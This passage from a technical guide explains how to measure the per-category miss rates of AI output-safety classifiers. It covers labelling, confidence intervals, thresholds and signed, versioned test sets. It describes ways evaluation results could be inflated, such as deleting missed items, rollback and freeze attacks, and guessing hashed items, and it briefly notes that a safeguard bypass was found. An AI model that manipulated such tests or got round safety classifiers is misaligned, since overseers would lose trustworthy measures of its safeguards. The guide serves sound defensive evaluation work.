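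Using several classifiers to find items also helps. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, took 200 high-scoring tweets from each of ten models and labelled the combined pool, half of which was hateful. The pool did not depend on one model's blind spots, but it excluded any tweet that all ten scored low. The operator can fill part of that gap with random responses and expert-written items, and should record how it obtained each item.

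### Labelling and agreement

At least two people label each item without seeing the classifier's score or each other's answer. They follow the guide even where they disagree with it. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), where a small change to a clause can reverse the correct answer, annotators had to set aside personal preference and general ideas of safety.

Suppose two labellers read 100 items for the chat app:

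| | B: threat | B: no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: threat | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: no threat | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 85 items, but they would agree on some even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A says "threat" half the time and B 45% of the time, so by chance both would say "threat" for 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of items and "no threat" for 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%. Pe is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

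Kappa depends heavily on how common violations are. Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.813 for their 4,000 posts. On the 1,000 random posts, the annotators agreed on 96.9%, disagreeing about only 31. But if each annotator marked about 2.7% as unsafe, they would agree on 94.7% by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.41. (The same estimate for all 4,000 posts gives 0.81, which matches the published figure.) The low value reflects a real difficulty, since the annotators disagreed about more posts than the 27 they finally called unsafe. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa values cannot be compared reliably across studies, so the operator should publish each category's raw counts alongside its kappa.

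Somebody then has to settle the disagreements. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators resolved 21 of the 31 by discussion, and a third annotator decided the other ten. Most disagreements across the whole dataset concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats. If one part of the guide causes many disagreements, the operator should rewrite it and have the affected items relabelled.

Discarding contested items makes the labels cleaner but probably makes the test easier, because text that confuses labellers may well confuse a classifier. Choi and colleagues kept an item only if at least two of their three language models chose the same category, which removed 4.8% of the generated items. An operator can instead keep the contested items that the policy settles, mark them, and report recall with and without them.

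Agreement can also be overstated when reviewers audit existing labels, because it is easier to accept an answer than to reach the same one independently. When people with banking experience audited the models' labels for Choi and colleagues' finance items, kappa was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses.

For each item, the operator records the first two labels, the final label, the reason for any change and the policy version. Without the version, nobody can tell later whether an odd label is a mistake or was correct under an older policy. The operator also records the version in the set's manifest.

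### When the reference label is wrong

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) examined their small classifier's errors on five public sets of prompts. Some were real misses, such as harmful requests wrapped in a long story about a fictional hacker. Others were harmless prompts labelled "unsafe", such as "How can I wipe out the competition and emerge victorious?" and a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number. Some were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which the dataset's makers had cut from longer conversations and labelled according to the whole conversation.

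Every miss that Zaratiana and colleagues examined in OpenAI's moderation set was a personal account of injury or self-harm. They consider "safe" a defensible answer for these. An operator that wants to offer help to people who describe self-harm might well disagree, and should state in its guide how to label such accounts.

Zaratiana and colleagues say that a substantial portion of the apparent misses had debatable labels, but give no count. They were also judging their own classifier, and they checked only a subset of its disagreements with the labels. This check would not find harmful prompts that were both labeled and classified as safe.

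Wrong labels distort the measured miss rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose the chat app's set has 200 items labelled as threats, but six are harmless. The classifier misses 4 of the 194 real threats, so its true miss rate is 2.1%. It also correctly passes the six harmless items, which the test counts as misses. The measured miss rate is therefore 10/200, or 5%, more than double the true one. If the classifier had missed 78 of the real threats, the same six labels would have raised the miss rate only from 40.2% to 42%.

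Labelling a real threat as "permitted" hides a miss when the classifier passes it, because the test counts the result as correct. Suppose a test set contains 200 real threats, 6 of them mislabelled this way, and the classifier passes all 6. If it also misses 4 of the 194 correctly labelled threats, the measured miss rate is 4/194, or 2.1%, while the true rate is 10/200, or 5%.

Labeling errors may be common. In *Protect* (2025), a language model rechecked safety data and assigned different labels to about 21% of the items, mostly by marking flagged items as acceptable. The model may have been wrong in some cases, but if even a small fraction of these differences were errors in the original labels, they would distort a miss rate of 2%.

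After the first test run, the operator should have people reread all the apparent misses and a random sample of the items the classifier seemed to get right, without telling them which are which. Rereading only the apparent misses can remove misses but never add any, so the measured miss rate could only fall.

### Keeping training data out of the test set

The simplest way to check that test items are held out is to look for runs of words they share with the training data. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no runs of ten or more words shared between its training and test data. This check misses paraphrases, which is why *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact duplicates does not end contamination.

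A second check compares meanings. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar training item. In *StepGuard* (2026), at least 99.7% of the test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to their nearest training example. The researchers note that similarity alone cannot show whether an overlap helped the classifier. A strict cut-off within the test set may also delete pairs that the operator included deliberately and that the set needs, such as a threat and a dinner plan that both begin "I know what time you leave work".

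Removing duplicates does not help if the operator splits the data badly. Suppose a user drafts 20 messages to the same former partner. If the operator assigns each message at random to training or testing, the classifier can learn the names and grievances from the training messages and recognise them in the test messages. *HateCheck* (2020) warns that hate-speech datasets have biases towards particular topics and authors, and that classifiers can do deceptively well on held-out items by learning simple rules. The operator should therefore put all items from the same conversation, author or generation template in the same set.

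An operator that buys its classifier usually cannot inspect the training data. *HateModerate* compared existing models, so its test portion included only newly created datasets that none of the models had trained on. The chat app's operator can likewise avoid testing on training data by using items written or collected after the supplier released the classifier.

Finally, the operator marks each item's language, length and explicitness. Suppose a classifier catches 76 of 80 explicit threats and 4 of 20 veiled ones. Its recall is 80% overall, but 95% for explicit threats and 20% for veiled ones. Each subgroup needs enough items for its recall figure to be reliable.

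### Disturbing, dangerous and illegal material

Labelling these test sets requires people to review disturbing material. Choi and colleagues used volunteer annotators, briefed them on the content, encouraged breaks and let them stop at any time. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, annotators could skip images they were uncomfortable reviewing. Operators should also allow skipping, but pass skipped items to a labeller who is willing to review them. Otherwise the worst material drops out, and the test measures recall only on milder items.

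Few people should have access to the test set. Majumdar and colleagues stored their data on their institutions' own systems and plan to release it only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. An operator that draws on live traffic should replace names and addresses with invented ones rather than delete them, because deletion could make a threat such as "I'll be waiting at 14 Mill Lane" harmless. For weapons and similar subjects, an expert can write responses with a crucial step missing or wrong, as long as the labelling guide counts such responses as violations.

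For some categories, it may be illegal for the operator to hold any examples. Many countries make it a crime to possess sexual images of children, and testing a filter may not be a defence. Generating the images with a model does not avoid the problem. The operator should get legal advice before collecting any such material. A body with legal authority to hold it may be willing to run the classifier on its own premises and return only the counts. Anthropic's work with the NNSA is a partial precedent, since the agency kept its classified material and checked results on substitutes.

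If nobody can lawfully test a category for misses, the operator should list its miss rate as unknown. The operator can still measure false positives on lawful text that resembles forbidden text, such as a parent's question about a child's rash.

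## Measuring the miss rate in each category

With the test set built, the operator runs every item through the deployed classifier, at the deployed thresholds, and counts the misses in each category. Suppose the operator of the chat app has switched to a better classifier and gets these results on 1,000 violating responses:

| Category | Violating items | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
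| Harassment | 600 | 576 | 24 | 96% |
| Sexual content | 300 | 285 | 15 | 95% |
| Threats | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Self-harm | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 949 | 51 | 94.9% |

The last line gives pooled recall, which ignores categories and counts all violating items together. A month later the supplier updates the classifier, and it now catches only 8 of the 20 self-harm items. The miss rate for self-harm has tripled, from 20% to 60%. How visible this is depends on the summary the operator uses:

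| Summary | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled recall | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Plain average of the four recalls | 90.25% | 80.25% |
| Recall in the worst category | 80% | 40% |

Pooled recall barely moves because self-harm makes up only 2% of the items. Pooled recall also depends on which items the operator put in the set. If the operator added another 1,000 harassment items and the classifier caught 96% of them, pooled recall would be 95.05% even with self-harm recall at 40%, higher than before the update. Unless the test set has the same mix of violations as live traffic, pooled recall doesn't estimate the share of all violations that the filter catches.

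The plain average gives every category the same weight, so it drops by ten points. But it can hide a change, because a ten-point gain for threats would cancel a ten-point loss for self-harm. It is also sensitive to chance in small categories. One more miss in self-harm lowers it by 1.25 points, while one more in harassment lowers it by 0.04.

Recall in the worst category shows the problem most clearly, but small categories can look bad by chance. Suppose a test set has ten categories with 20 items each, and the classifier's true recall is 90% in all of them. At least one category will still show recall of 80% or less about 76% of the time. The operator should therefore publish recall for every category and treat a bad result in a small one as a reason to collect more items.

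### How precise a recall figure is

A classifier that catches 270 of 300 violating items has a recall of 90%, and so does one that catches 27 of 30. The smaller test is much weaker evidence, so its confidence interval is wider. If the operator repeated a test many times with fresh items and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true recall.

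The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured recall and n is the number of violating items. When the classifier catches 27 of 30 items, the interval runs from 79.3% to 100.7%, although recall cannot exceed 100%. When it catches all 30, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that 30 items are enough to prove the classifier never misses.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many independent items follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results with a known true accuracy. With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They also argue that the problem remains in a large benchmark made up of small parts, because each part needs its own interval.

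They recommend the Wilson interval, which includes every true recall that is reasonably compatible with the measured result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 270 of 300, p is 0.9, z²/2n is 0.0064 and z²/n is 0.0128. The centre is 0.9064/1.0128 = 0.895, and the half-width is 0.034, so the interval runs from about 86.1% to 92.9%. With 27 of 30, it runs from about 74.4% to 96.5%, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 25.6%.

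The free Python library SciPy calculates the interval in two lines of code. Bowyer and colleagues found that a simple Bayesian interval works equally well. The older Clopper–Pearson interval is safe but usually wider than necessary.

All these methods assume that the items are independent. Suppose the 300 items consist of 30 threats, each in ten slightly different wordings, and the classifier either catches all ten versions or misses all ten. The operator then has only 30 independent results, so the interval should be 74.4% to 96.5%. Bowyer and colleagues found that even a standard correction for grouping gave unreliable intervals on small test sets, and they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

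The interval covers only random sampling error. It does not account for wrong reference labels, or for test items that are easier than the outputs users see.

### When the test finds no misses

A classifier that catches 300 of 300 items may still have a miss rate of about 1%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent items is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would produce no misses 5% of the time satisfies (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small, m ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

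For 300 items the limit is 3/300, or 1%. For the 20 self-harm items it would be 15% (14% without the approximation), so even a perfect result would be consistent with missing one item in seven. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit for 300 items, about 1.3%, mainly because it allows for error in both directions. The rule also works for false positives. In the test of Anthropic's nuclear classifier, finding no false alarms on about 80 benign prompts was consistent with a false-positive rate of up to nearly 4%.

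Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful cybersecurity content, with recall pooled across categories. The accompanying text does not give the number of examples. If the classifiers missed nothing, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% with 100 examples, or 0.3% with 1,000. If "saturate" means 99% of 1,000 examples, all ten misses could be in one category with 20 examples, where recall would be 50%.

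### How many violating items a category needs

The operator can work out the number of items before collecting them. Let d be the acceptable margin on either side of the measured recall. Setting d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the recall the operator expects, perhaps from a pilot test. For an expected recall of 90% and a margin of three percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385. Other combinations give:

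| Expected recall | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73 | 203 | 457 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 865 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 2,401 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. An operator who doesn't know what recall to expect can use the 50% row, which requires the most items.

The formula uses the textbook interval, so it is too optimistic for small sets and high recall. With 73 items, a classifier that caught 69 would have a recall of 94.5% and a Wilson interval of 86.7% to 97.8%, which extends nearly eight points below the measured value. The operator should check the planned number of items with the Wilson formula and add more if the lower end is too far below the measured recall.

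Showing that the miss rate is below some limit requires a different calculation. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, the operator needs 299 items with no misses, or 473 with one. The operator should choose the number of items before testing, because adding items after a bad result and stopping after a good one makes the classifier look better than it is.

These sample sizes are hard to reach for rare content. If threats made up 0.05% of responses, the operator would have to read about 770,000 randomly sampled responses to find 385 threats. The operator can instead use expert-written and model-generated items, or accept a wide confidence interval and publish it.

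### Choosing a threshold for each category

A low threshold catches more threats and blocks more harmless responses. The operator chooses it on tuning data, which are labelled items that appear neither in the classifier's training data nor in the held-out test set. Suppose the chat app has a tuning set for threats with 100 threats and 2,000 permitted responses from random traffic:

| Threshold | Threats missed, of 100 | Permitted responses flagged, of 2,000 | Extra false alarms per extra threat caught |
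|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 4 | |
| 0.4 | 16 | 10 | about 70 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 30 | about 290 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 100 | about 1,750 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 340 | about 8,000 |

The last column is based on an assumed rate of 500 threats per million live responses (0.05%). Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 catches another 9% of these threats, or 45. It also wrongly flags another 0.3% of the permitted responses, or about 3,000, which is roughly 70 false alarms for each extra threat caught.

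The operator now has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to avoid one missed threat. If the limit is 500, the best threshold in the table is 0.3. Going down to 0.2 would add about 1,750 false alarms for each further threat caught. The limit will differ between categories, because a missed insult does less damage than a missed threat, so the thresholds should differ too. The choice also depends on what happens to flagged responses. If they go to human reviewers, a threshold of 0.3 gives the reviewers about 15,000 false alarms to read per million responses.

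Automatic methods for picking a threshold make this decision without the operator's input. Youden's index picks the threshold with the largest difference between recall and the false-positive rate, which is 0.2 here. It weights the two rates equally, but permitted responses outnumber threats by about 2,000 to 1, so one missed threat counts as much as about 2,000 false alarms.

Maximising F1 can also lead to too many false alarms if violations are much more common in the test set than in real traffic. Harsh and colleagues defend counting Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe partly because it raised F1 from 61.3 to 75.6 (out of 100), but 55% of their test items were unsafe. If 1% of responses were violations, with the same recall and false-positive rates as in their test, the change would lower F1 from about 11 to under 4.

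The tuning set should include permitted responses sampled at random from traffic. Near-misses are permitted responses that resemble violations (such as a dinner plan that reads like a threat). They are useful for finding weaknesses, but they cause more false alarms than ordinary responses do, so a false-positive rate based only on them would overestimate the rate in live traffic. The operator can report the near-miss rate separately.

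After choosing a threshold of 0.3, the operator runs the held-out test, where the classifier misses 8 of 80 threats. This 10% miss rate is close to the 9% on the tuning data. The test rate will often be somewhat higher than the tuning rate, because the chosen threshold may have suited the tuning items by luck. If the operator had chosen the threshold on the test set, the same kind of luck could have made the published miss rate too low. The effect can be considerable in a small category. With only 20 violating items for tuning, each one changes the miss rate by five points, and the results at two neighbouring thresholds may differ by a single item.

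Some published scores, such as the area under the precision–recall curve that OpenAI reports for its moderation model, avoid choosing a threshold by averaging over all of them. Another is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random violating item scores higher than a random permitted one. Suppose every threat scores between 0.35 and 0.45 and every permitted response scores below 0.3. Both areas are then a perfect 1, because the classifier ranks every threat above every permitted response, but a filter with its threshold at 0.5 misses every threat. The areas help an operator choose between classifiers, since this one would work very well with a threshold of 0.32, but they don't measure the miss rate at the threshold actually deployed.

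### The safety margin for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this trade-off for the classifiers that check requests to Claude Fable 5 and the model's outputs for dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of blocked requests a "safety margin". The margin for Fable 5, which launched in June 2026, was much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to miss fewer harmful requests but block many more benign ones, and knew that this would frustrate users.

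A wider margin has the same effect as a lower threshold, and it makes false positives harder to measure. Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into prohibited uses (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use (such as writing exploits), low-risk dual use (such as scanning public systems) and benign use (such as debugging). The classifiers should block prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. Anthropic expects them to allow many low-risk requests too, but they block a large fraction of them as part of the margin.

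Suppose a tester has 1,000 benign requests and 1,000 low-risk ones, and the classifier blocks 50 of the benign and 600 of the low-risk requests. The false-positive rate is 5% if only the benign requests count as permitted, and 32.5% if both groups do. Reporting a separate block rate for each group avoids this ambiguity.

After researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% applies only to that technique, so it is not the recall for all harmful cybersecurity requests.

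In biology, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. When Fable 5 launched, the system blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology queries sent to the other model by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier generally still catches harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate. Letting more requests through an unchanged classifier would normally add misses, but better training can reduce both misses and false positives, so readers can't tell from the 85% drop whether misses rose or fell.

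Figures for the next model, Fable 5.1, are also hard to compare. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, a count that may include correct interventions. Anthropic says it also changed the policy to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so some blocks that were correct for Fable 5 would be errors for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 still has a wider margin than Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model. None of these figures gives a miss rate for one category at a stated setting, which an operator would need to judge whether the margin is justified.

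### Responses that break more than one rule

A response can belong to several categories. Suppose the chat app's model drafts: "Send the money tonight, you pathetic little man, or I'll be waiting at your door." The reference labels are threats and harassment. How well the classifier did depends on the scoring rule:

| Classifier flags | Any flag counts | By category | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
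| Threats and harassment | Caught | Both caught | Right |
| Harassment only | Caught | Harassment caught, threat missed | Wrong |
| Threats, harassment and self-harm | Caught | Both caught, one false positive | Wrong |
| Self-harm only | Caught | Both missed, one false positive | Wrong |
| Nothing | Missed | Both missed | Wrong |

Counting any flag as a detection works only if every flag leads to the same action. If a draft contains a threat but the classifier flags it only for self-harm, the filter might show the user a helpline number and let the threat through. Scoring by category counts this as a missed threat, even though the overall verdict of "unsafe" was right.

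The draft counts once in the recall for threats and once in the recall for harassment, so the category totals can add up to more than the number of responses. An operator who also reports pooled recall should state whether it counts responses or labels. Listing the wrong categories that missed threats were assigned to is also useful. If most of them are under harassment, the labelling guide or the classifier's category descriptions may need a clearer boundary between the two.

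Exact match, the strictest rule, counts an item as correct only if the answer matches the reference label for every policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses it to score both sizes of GPT-OSS Safeguard, giving the models several policies at once. The larger model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI's internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%, and gpt-5-thinking, a general model, scored 43.2%.

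These scores do not mean that the models miss half of all violations, because an item counts as correct only if the model is right on every policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If there were ten and errors were independent, a model with 92.6% accuracy on each policy would match all ten for 46.3% of items. With five policies, the same score would require 86% accuracy on each. On OpenAI's older moderation set, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 of 82.9 (out of 100), although that test used different items and a different measure.

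Exact match also treats misses and false alarms as the same error. Suppose two classifiers each label 100 responses, and every response violates one policy. Both label 46 responses exactly right, so both score 46% on exact match. On the other 54, classifier A flags nothing and misses every violation, while classifier B flags the right policy and one wrong one, so it misses none. If most responses were harmless, a classifier that never flags anything would score well on exact match, just as it does on accuracy.

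OpenAI did not publish recall for each policy in this test or separate misses from false alarms. The scores therefore support its comparison between models on a demanding task, but an operator cannot use them to estimate how many threats would get through.

### The minimum table

The medical reporting standard *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) covers most of what a reader needs. It lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report, including the cross tabulation of test results against the correct answers, accuracy with confidence intervals, and the planned sample size with the reason for it. Researchers should also state the cut-offs, whether they chose them in advance, and how they handled unclear results.

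A published standard does not guarantee complete reports. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies in the journal *European Radiology*. Fewer than 20% included the cross tabulation, and fewer than 20% explained the sample size.

For an output filter, readers should demand at least the columns below, which are a recommendation based on the medical standard. The table shows the chat app's results before the supplier's update.

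| Category | Caught / violating items | Recall (95% Wilson interval) | Wrongly flagged / permitted items | False-positive rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 576 / 600 | 96.0% (94.1–97.3%) | 40 / 2,000 | 2.0% | 0.5 |
| Sexual content | 285 / 300 | 95.0% (91.9–96.9%) | 16 / 2,000 | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| Threats | 72 / 80 | 90.0% (81.5–94.8%) | 32 / 2,000 | 1.6% | 0.3 |
| Self-harm | 16 / 20 | 80.0% (58.4–91.9%) | 10 / 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.4 |

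*Classifier version 4.2, policy version 7, test set version 3. The operator fixed the thresholds on separate tuning data. A flag counts only in its own category, and an unreadable answer counts as no flag.*

The miss rate for self-harm could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. The operator would need about 250 self-harm items instead of 20 to narrow that range to roughly five percentage points on either side. The version numbers let a reader check whether a later table describes the same classifier, policy and test items. Bossuyt and colleagues also warn that a test's accuracy varies with the setting, so the same classifier could have quite different recall in another app.

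## Versioning and signing the test set

The operator of the chat app published a recall of 90% for threats, measured on version 3 of its test set. Readers have to take its word that nobody altered version 3 before the test. If several employees can edit the files, the operator can't be sure either. Several changes would raise the figure without improving the classifier:

| Change | Recall for threats |
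|---|---|
| None | 72/80 = 90% |
| Delete six of the eight missed threats | 72/74 = 97% |
| Relabel the same six as permitted | 72/74 = 97% |
| Go back to version 2, which has fewer veiled threats | 58/60 = 97% |
| Draw five sets of 80 threats from a larger pool and report the best result | about 94% on average |

The last figure is due entirely to luck. If the true recall is 90%, the filter misses eight threats on average in a set of 80, but the lowest count among five such sets is only about five.

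A test set can be altered or replaced without anyone cheating. An engineer might delete items that the classifier always fails because they look like mistakes, or a script might still load last spring's version. Hashes, signatures and version checks can expose deleted items, edited labels and substituted sets. Exposing selective reporting is harder because it requires a record of every run.

### How hashes and signatures work

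A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the operator hashes the file of threats on Monday and gets the same value on Friday, the file is unchanged.

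A list of hashes is not enough, because somebody who edits a file can also edit the list. The list also needs a digital signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a signing program generates the signature with a private key and how anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for an altered list. The public key needs protection too, because if the classifier's trainers could replace it in the test program, they could sign a doctored set with their own private key.

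A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed this exact list and that the files have not changed since. It does not prove that the labels are correct, that the items represent the app's traffic, or that the operator reported every run. Signing also does not keep the items secret, because it does not encrypt them.

Readers still have to decide whether they trust the signer. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends deciding this before checking the signature. If a signed claim later turns out to be false, readers know whose claims to trust less.

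### A sample manifest

The operator lists the hashes in a manifest and signs that. A manifest for version 3 might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
Test set:              chat-app-safety
Version:               3
Date:                  14 September 2026
Valid until:           31 December 2026
Policy version:        7
Previous version:      2 (manifest hash 5b1e...c07d)

Category               Violating items
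Harassment             600
Sexual content         300
Threats                80
Self-harm              20
Permitted items, shared by all categories: 2,000

File                   SHA-256 hash
harassment.jsonl       c41a...92fe
sexual-content.jsonl   08d7...b3a5
threats.jsonl          e96b...17c4
self-harm.jsonl        3fa2...6d08
permitted.jsonl        71cc...e45b
labelling-guide.pdf    ad50...2f99
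```

Each data file contains the items and their reference labels, so editing a label changes the file's hash. A reader can see from the manifest's counts, without opening the files, that self-harm has only 20 items. Each new manifest also contains the hash of the previous one, so if somebody later alters the manifest for version 2, its hash no longer matches the one in version 3.

Any change to the test set creates a new version, even a change to a single label. The operator keeps the old versions so that people can reproduce old results. The operator also keeps the file format constant, because saving the same items with different line endings changes the hash and causes a false alarm.

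CoSAI recommends one signed manifest for all the files in a model rather than a signature for each file. The same advice suits a test set. If each file had its own signature, somebody could combine the current self-harm file with last year's threats file, and every signature would still be valid. The Update Framework's *Security*, which documents a widely known design for secure software updates, lists this "mix-and-match" attack among those to prevent.

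The test set needs exact hashes because an approximate fingerprint would not be precise enough to reveal small changes. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* describes a tool that estimates how similar two datasets are, with an error of up to about 5% when the fingerprint contains 400 hashes. Relabelling six of the chat app's 3,000 items would leave the two versions about 99.6% similar, and a difference of about 0.4% is well within that error.

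### From approval to a signed result

The following recommended procedure adapts software-signing practice to test sets. It starts with an approver who does not train or tune the classifier. The approver gets a list of every item added, deleted or relabelled since version 2, with the reason for each change and whether the classifier missed the item. If six of the seven deleted threats were misses, the approver should ask for a very good explanation before signing.

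The operator can make a stolen key less dangerous by requiring more than one signature. If any two of three approvers must sign, a thief needs two keys. The Update Framework recommends such thresholds, along with a fast way to replace compromised keys.

The test program then checks the set before every run. It verifies the signature, recomputes the hash of every file and compares the results with the manifest. It also checks that the version is current and rejects any file in the folder that the manifest doesn't list, since somebody could add 100 easy threats without touching the signed files. CoSAI advises verifying a model immediately before loading it, which leaves little time for tampering after the check. If a check fails, the program stops without producing a result and alerts somebody.

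Verification software can be faulty. Sigstore's *Releases*, the change history of an open-source signing library, records a bug in its command-line tool that was fixed in version 1.0.1. When verification failed, the tool still reported that it had passed and returned a success code. An automatic test would have continued with an altered set. The operator should occasionally change one label in a copy of the set and confirm that the test program does not run on it.

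After a successful check, the program runs the classifier on the items and signs the result. A signed recall figure alone would leave plenty of room for manipulation, so the result also needs to identify everything that produced it:

| Field in the signed result | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Version 3, hash of its manifest | An easier set |
| Classifier | Version 4.2, hash of its files | Testing a better classifier than users get |
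| Thresholds | 0.3 for threats, hash of the settings file | Lower thresholds during the test only |
| Test code | Hash of the program | A looser rule for what counts as a detection |
| Run number | 17 | Leaving out bad runs |
| Counts by category | 72 of 80 threats caught | Hiding a weak category in an average |

An operator that rents a classifier usually cannot hash its files. It can record the supplier's version name and the date, but then it relies on the supplier not to change the model without changing the name.

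Existing formats cover part of this. CoSAI describes signed claims in which a named party attests that a model has a certain property, such as a score on a benchmark dataset. The in-toto framework for signed statements about software has a test-result format with fields for the overall result, the configuration and the tests that passed, failed or raised warnings. An operator could list the categories in the test fields and the hashes under configuration, but should not publish the names of failed items if those names reveal the items' content.

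The test program signs results automatically, so its key is stored on a connected computer and is easier to steal than an approver's key. The Update Framework advises placing little trust in such keys. If the operator uses separate keys for signing results and approving test sets, someone who steals the program's key could forge results but could not approve a new test set.

Numbering the runs makes it harder to report only the best one. The program records each run before it starts and adds the result afterwards, so a reader who sees results for runs 14, 15 and 17 can ask what happened to run 16. But anyone who has the test items and the classifier can test privately with another program and start an official run only once the result looks good. Run numbers can't reveal these private tests, so the operator also has to restrict access to the items.

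### Old versions with valid signatures

The signature on version 2 remains valid after the operator releases version 3. If somebody replaces the current folder with the old one, including its manifest and signature, the set is complete, its hashes are correct and the signature check passes. The chat app's measured recall for threats then rises to 97%.

The Update Framework calls this a rollback attack. In software, the attacker offers an old program that has known security holes but still has a genuine signature. The framework defends against it by never accepting files older than those already seen. The chat app's test program can likewise store the highest version number it has used and refuse anything lower. A newly installed test program has no stored number, so it needs another source for the current version number.

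In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying version 3 after version 4 has come out. The program accepts it because it has never received a higher version number. An expiry date limits the damage, because version 3 stops working on 31 December unless an approver renews it. The operator can shorten this period with a heartbeat, a small signed statement that names the current version and is issued, for example, every week. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls heartbeats by far the most controversial part of The Update Framework's design and says that they address a fairly narrow threat. For a test set that changes a few times a year, an expiry period of a few months may be enough.

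An attacker who has obtained the keys can also release a version numbered 999,999, which makes the program reject the real version 4 as out of date. Requiring each version number to be exactly one higher than the last prevents this.

These checks protect the operator, but outsiders can't see whether the operator performed them. A public append-only log, which anyone can read and which accepts new entries only at the end, gives outsiders some evidence. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single root hash remains. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root hash, which outsiders can compare with copies they saved earlier. The log's operator can prove that a log of a million entries includes a certain manifest by supplying only about 20 hashes.

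The chat app's operator would register the hash of each manifest, each run number and each signed result. If it published a result on 1 October using version 2 of the test set, readers could see that it had registered version 3 on 14 September. They could also see if it had registered three runs but published only one.

*RFC 9943 SCITT Architecture* (2026), from the internet standards body IETF, compares registering a signed statement in such a log to having it notarised. The service confirms that the statement meets its registration policy before recording it, but registration does not make a test set good. Microsoft describes a similar service that issues a receipt for each entry.

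A log can also expose a forged approval. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* argues that logging every signature helps stop a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it. This works only if someone at the company monitors the log for unauthorised signatures.

### Hashes that reveal test items

Anyone can check a guess at a hashed text by hashing the guess and comparing, even though nobody can turn the hash back into text. Suppose the operator publishes a separate hash for every item so that readers can count how many items changed between versions. An employee of the classifier's supplier could hash a million common threats, such as "I know where you live", and look for matches. The supplier could then train on the matching items, which would no longer be held out.

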